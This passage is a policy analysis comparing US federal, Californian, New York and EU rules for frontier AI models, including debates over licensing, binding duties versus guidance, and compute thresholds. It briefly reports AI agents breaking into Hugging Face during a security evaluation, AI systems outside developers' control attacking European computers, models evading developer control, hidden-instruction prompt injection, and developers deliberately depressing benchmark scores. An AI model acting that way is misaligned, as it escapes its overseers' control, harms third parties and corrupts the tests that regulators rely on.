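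The framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary review could do little about those models anyway, since their developers have no reason to submit them. Some American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

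The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies shown the final text could not scan or photograph it, so they are working partly from memory. One person described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless declined to produce key documents in the autumn.

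### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. In his article for the center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that no single step created this system, but the government now sets the standard for a model, decides who gets early access and tells the company when it can release the model to the public. Two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it had watched Anthropic lose its two newest products, so Conner doubts that OpenAI agreed freely. In a later article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

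*What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion as the administration's opponents.

The administration says the programme is voluntary. The order explicitly disclaims licensing, and Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". No company is legally required to submit a model. There is no public evidence that the government threatened OpenAI. The company had given federal testers early access to its models since 2024 and may have had its own reasons to keep cooperating.

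The administration is formally right, since a developer that released a model without asking anyone would not break the order. But the Commerce Department has shown that it can take a model off the market within days and set terms for its return, and it has kept the power to do so again. A developer with a very capable model would therefore be reckless to ignore a request from the government. The department's power also weakens the prediction that courts would stop a permit system. A court can strike down a general rule that no statute supports, but a private letter under an export law does have statutory support, and the company that receives it may prefer to settle quickly.

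The arrangement may be worse than a licensing system. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, but developers here cannot be confident of doing either. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what the Biden administration had put in place. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, likewise considers Biden's proposals flawed but at least predictable.

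Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. Nothing like this is known to have happened. However, the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and some observers suspected that the June order was part of the same dispute. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He proposes that Congress grant that power, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

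### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. If the test is badly designed, no expert outside the process is in a position to notice. For instance, a benchmark might reward a model for recognising well-known flaws but miss its ability to find new ones. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration.

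The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

An outside assessor would need time, and a 30-day window leaves little. The Federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. The proposal would make errors in the test easier to catch, but it wouldn't help developers predict whether their models are covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public threshold of compute or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review while the test itself stayed secret.

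### California's SB 53

State laws set the binding US rules for developers of the strongest models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 had the same general threshold, so the imagined 400-billion-parameter model again falls below it.

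The law puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which the federal order does not cover. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a simpler report at release and report critical safety incidents.

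SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain model behaviors, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control. The EU's definition of systemic risk is much wider, since it also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

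Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of a security evaluation, and there are no reports that they injured anyone, which probably explains why Axios concluded that state laws don't cover the break-in. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report.

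Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and trivial for the largest developers. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more than the fines because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following its own framework. California can't order a company to withdraw a model under the law, and each company decides in its framework how much risk is acceptable.

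### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with stricter terms, including fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

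The main differences are in reporting and supervision. A developer has 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Attempts to override state law

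Developers would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from writing their own AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress used a budget bill to propose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directs the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and states that have them could lose some broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order. Either a court has to strike it down or Congress has to pre-empt it by passing a federal law that displaces it. The order therefore also directs the President's advisers to draft such a law.

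OpenAI has proposed a compromise it calls "reverse federalism". As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, Congress would write the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Developers would keep roughly the duties they have now, but states could no longer add to them. How well this would serve the public depends on how often Congress would update the law, since the states have so far acted much faster than Congress.

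Congress had several other bills before it in 2026. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight of the strongest models to a civilian-led federal framework, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security tests. None had become law by autumn.

### Triggers and duties compared

| | EU | US federal government | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
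|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; Commission can designate others | Classified test of cyber capability | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | None by law; voluntary access for up to 30 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Publish and follow a safety framework |
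| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No public process | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None under the order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes, under the AI Act | Not under the order; used export controls in June 2026 | No | No |
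| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Framework complete but unpublished | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

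## The case for binding duties and the case for guidance

These differences reflect two arguments about how best to prevent harm from a model that thousands of products share. The first is for binding duties on the few companies that develop the most capable models. The second is for giving guidance and testing tools to everyone who uses AI, and relying on existing laws against particular kinds of harm for punishment.

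### One flaw in many products

EU legislators wrote in Recital 101 of the AI Act that providers of general-purpose models have "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain", because many other companies' products depend on these models. Suppose a model tends to follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads, and 2,000 companies have built products on it. The hospital, the bank and the school described earlier then share that weakness, and an attacker who finds a trick that works on one can try it on the others.

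Supporters of binding duties add that only the developer can find and fix many of these flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back". A hospital controls none of these things. If each of the 2,000 companies spent $50,000 testing for the same flaw, together they would spend $100 million and still couldn't repair the model.

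This reasoning doesn't cover every fault. If a bank's chatbot quotes an old price list, the bank has to fix it. The argument supports duties on developers in addition to those on downstream companies.

### Why competition matters

Developers might do all this without a law, since a dangerous model is bad for business. But Amodei argues in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

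An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Two developers are each about to release a model, and six more weeks of testing would lower the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. If both wait, each loses $50 million from delayed sales but gains $100 million from the lower risk. If only one waits, the risk falls by half as much, so each gains $50 million from the lower risk. But the one that waits loses $300 million in sales, $250 million of which goes to its rival.

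Each developer is better off releasing immediately, whatever its rival does. Both therefore do so, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had waited. A law that made both wait would leave both better off.

Amodei also describes an opposite pressure, a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice. But Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that he doesn't think this is enough, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. If five developers each independently had a 95% chance of behaving safely, the chance that all five did so would be only 77%.

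In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf shares the diagnosis but not the trust in Amodei. He calls the race between unregulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

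### Binding the few and sparing the rest

If the danger comes from the most capable models, the law can put its heaviest duties on their developers and leave most companies alone. The AI Act does this with its systemic-risk class, and California and New York do it with thresholds for compute and revenue.

The people who negotiated the Act regard binding duties as essential to the agreement. In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, lead negotiators from the Parliament and the Council wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission. Benifei and Artigas's *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) called for a strong Code that protected society against systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and asked her to reject any Code that fell short of the Act's principles.

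By November 2026 the Code was in place, and campaigners were more worried about whether the Commission would enforce the rules. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. As Uuk summarises it, they argue that systemic risk changed fundamentally in 2026, because models such as Mythos became dangerously good at cyberattacks and because AI systems outside their developers' control attacked European computers.

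The signatories want full enforcement, checks on what developers report, and EU support for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. They expect these measures to benefit European companies. That is plausible for companies that mainly buy access to American models and are affected by those models' faults, but less so for a European developer such as Mistral, which has to meet the same duties.

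CeSIA takes a similar view of voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November and promised shutdown mechanisms. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, CeSIA objected that the document has no means of enforcement.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his proposal on 30 November 2026. In June he had already said that transparency laws were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which have to pass rigorous tests. The November essay sets out five principles for a federal law:

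- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for risks related to biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, and even training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
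- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A much stronger model might have to wait before it could help develop the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The first two principles resemble the EU's rules, although the EU doesn't require approval before release. The last two go well beyond the AI Act. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. To keep China from catching up while American developers slow down, he would combine the new duties with export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft.

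He also wants a defined administrative process for decisions to block a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The Commerce Department's unpublished June order against his company's models largely fits that description.

The waiting period is a good test of Amodei's argument about competition. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore less than a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Critics can call this half-hearted, but a company would also behave this way if Amodei were right about the competitive disadvantage of acting alone.

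Other developers also want binding limits of some kind. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had also called for mandatory testing, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

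### Harm depends on use

Supporters of guidance start with the product a model is used in. In 2023, after the European Parliament voted to put duties on foundation models, representatives of European businesses wrote an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that the law would heavily regulate these models "regardless of their use cases". They feared for Europe's competitiveness and didn't think the rules would deal effectively with the real challenges.

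The same model output can be helpful or harmful depending on who asks for it. A programmer who asks a model to find a flaw in some software may want to repair it or to break in, and the request can look the same either way. A developer that tries to prevent the harm inside the model will therefore also refuse some honest users. For example, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A hospital or a bank knows its users and can set narrower limits.

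EU legislators accepted part of this argument, acknowledging in a recital to the Act that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or once deployers interact with it. If so, an assessment before release will miss some capabilities. Supporters of binding duties could reply that this is a reason to test both before and after release, and the Code does require monitoring after release. Their reply is strongest for dangers such as weapons, where even one misuse would be unacceptable.

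### Duties built on immature methods

A developer can comply with a duty to measure risk only as well as its methods allow. NIST has warned that pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, and in November 2026 it was still asking for comments on how to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone. If legislators require a particular test now, companies may have to keep running it after researchers have found a better one.

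Carey's example of the EU's fishing-net rules supports this premise, although Carey wants regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes a similar complaint about compute thresholds. On 30 November he criticised a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP as about 100 times below the level of the leading models, roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

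Legislators can also create a duty before companies have the means to meet it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* complained that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were about to apply even though standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 technical standards companies needed. The EU has since postponed those rules. They don't cover general-purpose models, but Article 55, which does, also leaves much of its detail to future standards.

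The AI Act allows for some learning. Under its recitals, the Commission should adjust the compute threshold as technology changes and add benchmarks, and the Code specifies methods that Article 55 leaves open. The objection is therefore weaker against a general duty to use state-of-the-art tests than against a duty that requires a specific test or sets a number.

### Guidance for everyone and penalties for harm

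Guidance can reach organisations that the EU's rules for models don't. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives little help to a hospital deciding how often its staff should check a chatbot's summaries. NIST's Generative AI Profile has suggestions for developers, buyers and users. A bank can adopt the ones that suit it, and NIST can replace a bad suggestion without asking Congress to amend a law.

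Supporters of guidance rely on existing law, not guidance alone, to deter reckless companies. If a bank refuses loans unfairly, the rules on lending apply whether a person or a model made the decision. If a company carelessly sells a product that injures someone, the victim can sue. Judges can then rule on an actual injury, while legislators have to guess which harms will occur. A company that expects to pay damages also has a reason to take care, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so.

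This premise is strong for ordinary products but weaker for reusable models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues explained that courts may struggle to establish whether the developer or a downstream company caused the harm. Liability also deters least when the damage would be more than the company could pay. A developer worth $10 billion has no more to lose from a $500 billion accident than from a $10 billion one.

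Rivalry with China is another argument for guidance. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a race that the United States has to win, and regulation as something that could slow it down. When the administration restricted the strongest American models in June 2026, Sacks, who had helped write the plan, warned that this risked undercutting the strategy, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. The case for guidance is therefore also an argument against some of the US government's own actions that summer.

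### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has long accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage at the public's expense. Fortune (2026) reports his claim that the company uses fear of AI's risks to influence legislation. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, quotes him in March calling a "permissioning regime" for models and chips "excessively heavy-handed".

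He repeated the charge when Amodei published his five principles. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that the rules would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He argued that a lab selling only one family of models could absorb them most easily, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If, for example, the required assessments and tests cost $5 million per model, a developer with one flagship model and $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of its revenue on them. A smaller company that makes 30 custom models for its customers would need $150 million.

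Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly argues that certification would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts. Meta, itself a large company, also complained that the EU's Code would hold back European companies building on Meta's models.

Whether Sacks's example describes a real law depends on who has to run the tests. Many custom models are fine-tuned versions of larger ones. In the EU, the Commission's one-third rule on modifications would exempt most companies that make them, but an American law without such a rule could cover them. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

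The charge also confuses motive with effect. Anthropic could gain from a law that protects the public, and good motives wouldn't stop a company from proposing one that crushes its competitors. Congress therefore has to look at what a rule would do, whoever suggested it. Fortune replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The car, aircraft and drug industries do, but large companies dominate them, so the comparison doesn't answer the worry about start-ups.

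Sacks also replies, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. This is true of any one company, and it is a fair test of their sincerity. But it doesn't address the argument about competition, that a company slowing down alone loses ground to rivals that carry on.

### Where the positions overlap

Sacks and Amodei disagree less than their exchanges suggest. In October Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft bill from Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Lawfare notes that Amodei has advised governments to "intervene as surgically as possible" and expects that both voluntary action and rules that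 bind everyone will be needed. Both men would spare small companies, though Lawfare adds that start-ups doubt whether exemptions based on revenue do so.

Both the EU and the United States combine binding and voluntary measures. The EU lets companies meet binding duties through a voluntary code, and the United States has backed its voluntary reviews with export controls. Virkkunen rejects the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites. She argues that regulation that supports innovation builds the trust innovation depends on, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

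Guidance can also come before law. Anthropic first committed to embedded evaluators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then recommended similar steps to the industry, and Amodei now wants Congress to require them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would likewise build on state laws, keeping the safety frameworks that California and New York already require and adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation. Trying a practice before requiring it lets legislators see whether it works, though this helps only if someone collects the results and companies don't cause serious harm in the meantime.

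Congress may soon have to choose between binding duties and guidance. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek's Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

### The four questions that divide them

The two sides disagree about what should trigger a duty. Supporters of the EU's approach want a trigger that applies before anyone is harmed, and training compute is the one available to them. Legislators can exempt almost all other developers if compute identifies the dangerous models reasonably well. Otherwise, they will impose duties on developers of some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and a trigger based on how a model is used or what it can do in tests would look better.

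Who should carry the duties depends on who can prevent the harm. A developer is best placed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and a bank is best placed to notice that its chatbot misleads customers. Most people on both sides would accept these examples, but they disagree about the many cases in between, such as an agent that misbehaves only when a downstream company connects it to a particular tool.

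Much of the case for guidance depends on developers maintaining safety even when it becomes expensive, and if they do, there is much less need for binding duties. The relevant evidence is how developers have behaved without a legal obligation, and whether anyone outside the company could have found out. Neither a voluntary promise nor a binding duty is worth much if nobody outside the company can check that it is being kept.

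Binding duties cost companies money and may delay useful products or keep out new competitors. Guidance is cheaper for companies, but if it fails, patients, customers and the public bear the harm. A law can also take years to pass and more years to correct, while an administration can drop or rewrite its guidance almost at once.

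## Does training compute identify the riskiest models?

The AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training compute to pick out the models that need the most attention. Compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a rough guide to the harm it might cause.

### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny, because it rises with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. They saw it as a first filter that a regulator would use to decide which models need evaluating. The results of those evaluations would then be used to decide what safeguards each model needs.

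Heim developed the argument further with Alexander Erben, Max Negele and Jaime Sevilla in one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. They cite data on 231 language models showing that those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text. Compute is a weaker predictor of a model's average performance over many tasks, and a poor predictor of its performance on any single task.

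Measuring compute takes a developer little effort, because it has to plan its use of chips anyway. A large training run is also difficult to hide. The example given earlier needed 10,000 chips for 30 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a cloud provider would notice a customer of that size. A regulator can also compare the two methods of estimation. If the estimate from hardware is 10^25 FLOP and the estimate from reported parameters and data is 3 × 10^24, the regulator can ask the developer to explain the difference.

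In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed the older Falcon model with 180 billion. By the Commission's formula, training Llama 3 took about a fifth as much compute.

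Both sides accepted that training compute was an imperfect proxy for risk. They disagreed about whether it was good enough to put into law, which depends partly on how quickly it becomes less reliable.

### More efficient training

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, for instance through better data. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 23, in three years.

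Suppose a developer trains a model in late 2026 with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. With the methods of late 2023, an equally capable model would have taken about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly ten times the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the leading model when legislators chose the threshold.

The price of using models has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, 750 times less. Prices also depend on chips, software and competition, so the 13-fold figure doesn't measure savings in training. It does mean an ability can go from expensive to almost free within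 two years.

The most capable model at any time is still likely to be one of the largest, so training compute can help identify it. According to the Joint Research Centre study, developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, and the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A fixed threshold is much worse at identifying later models, which can match the capabilities of leading models from a year or two earlier with far less compute.

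How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to warn regulators about new capabilities, missing the followers is tolerable. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits that purpose because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better one comes out. Anthropic found in June that even its small model Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code that had worried the US government. The best argument for tolerating followers is that defenders have had more time to prepare for them.

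### Computation spent on answering

A model also uses computation each time it answers. OpenAI's o1 and similar models improve their answers by first writing out long chains of reasoning. None of this computation counts towards the EU's threshold.

At two operations per parameter per token, the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier uses about 7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 19,500 tokens, it uses 40 times as much compute. Doing this 100 times and keeping the best answer uses 4,000 times as much. The model's training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in all three cases.

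*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the JRC studies, reports tests of models with and without this kind of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 44% of a set of hard science questions correctly, and o1-preview answered 72%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-preview 73%. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so some of the improvement may have come from extra training.

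Teaching a model to reason counts as training, but it can take little compute for the ability it adds. According to the Joint Research Centre study, DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute after the initial training on text, and the gain was disproportionately large. The study gives the equivalent share for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B as only about 1%. Two models with the same total training compute can therefore have quite different abilities. These methods still need a large amount of initial training before they work well across many tasks, according to the study.

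### Distillation

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much a small model can gain from distillation. It produced 800,000 examples, mostly with R1, and used them to fine-tune several smaller open-weight models, including a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the fine-tuned Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while R1 solved 79.8% and GPT-4o solved 9.3%.

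Alibaba had trained the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The distillation added well under 1% to that compute. DeepSeek also tried to teach the same Qwen model to reason by trial and error, without R1's examples, but that version solved only 47% of the problems.

Even much smaller models can improve this way. The Joint Research Centre study describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, with about 2% extra compute. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on that test. But these results are in mathematics, where good examples are easy to produce and check. Small models seem less flexible across fields, so a high score in one field is weak evidence that a model is dangerous in another.

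If a distilled model's training compute included the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, nearly every model distilled from a leading one would fall in the systemic-risk class, including many harmless ones. The Commission leaves that compute out, which gives developers a way to stay below the threshold. The study warns that each definition of compute gives developers an incentive to design models that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

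### How many models are above 10^25 FLOP?

When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, the Commission expected it to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above it.

Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would be above the threshold by the end of 2028. If the number grows steadily from Epoch AI's count, that implies roughly 50 to 80 by the end of 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that "tens of models" were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months, which is compatible with the forecast but too vague to confirm it. All of these counts rely partly on estimates because developers don't always publish their compute.

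The Joint Research Centre study recommends using a compute threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's threshold already covered more models than that in mid-2025. Providers of models that have fallen behind can try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission has to consider each case, which takes up staff time it needs for the strongest models.

### A score built from benchmarks

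Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measuring capability directly. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; GPQA-diamond, the hard science questions; the most difficult level of MATH; and HumanEval, a programming test. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for 69% of the variation, and it gives each model a single score:

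score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. The trial used GPT-4o, which got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests. These results give a score of 0.99, or 0.98 with the rounded weights shown here.

To save money, a developer would start with MMLU-Pro and stop if the model scored below 65%. Otherwise, the developer would run the science and mathematics tests next, and the remaining tests only if the model did well on those.

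The trial is also a useful test of the compute threshold. The table compares three models whose developers have published enough information to estimate their training compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those 37 billion.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Score | Above GPT-4o (0.99)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
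| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.83 | Yes |

Ranking the three models by training compute puts them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored much higher. Three models are a small sample, and the trial was only a demonstration. Llama would have ranked above GPT-4o if it had scored 15 percentage points higher on the science questions, but the DeepSeek-V3 result is harder to dismiss.

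The score can also understate a model's ability. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best open-weight models of its time, came third from bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It got 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so the staged procedure would have dropped it at the first step. Hobbhahn and colleagues knew about this failure and said a version for actual use would need much more care. A developer that wanted a low score could cause a similar failure on purpose. The researchers suggest prescribing exactly how to run the tests, and using the regulator's result if the regulator gets better performance with the same methods.

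Random errors matter less. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to the results, about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order.

The tests also go out of date quickly. HumanEval may no longer have separated the leading models by May 2025, and o3-mini had scored 95% on the hardest mathematics. The study therefore recommends new benchmarks and a new reference model every six months. By July 2025 it described o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Choosing the reference model is a policy decision because it determines how many models fall into the class.

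Developers also can't run the tests until they have a trained model, but they can estimate compute beforehand. A model can also know a lot of science without being unusually dangerous. The study proposes adding two tests of how well models work as agents, which seem more relevant to cyberattacks, but they weren't part of the trial.

### Counting users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues suggest measuring a model's reach by having each company that offers it report how many people in the EU used it each month, counting only those who sent more than a set number of requests. The regulator would then add up the companies' figures for each model. They suggest a threshold in the millions of users, far above the 10,000 business users at which the Act already presumes high impact.

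This trigger addresses different risks from the other two. A chatbot that slightly favours one political position makes little difference to a single user, but it could affect public debate if ten million people use it. A model doesn't have to be advanced for this to happen. Röttger and colleagues think such harm is almost certainly occurring already, though it is unlikely to be catastrophic.

Counting users is harder when companies connect to a model through an API. If a travel company serves 200,000 customers through one account, the model's developer sees one user. The travel company would have to report its own customers, and some people would then be counted twice. User counts also leave out people who run an open-weight model privately. They would miss a model that only 50 people use, even if those people use it to develop a weapon, and they aren't available until after release.

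### Adding safety tests

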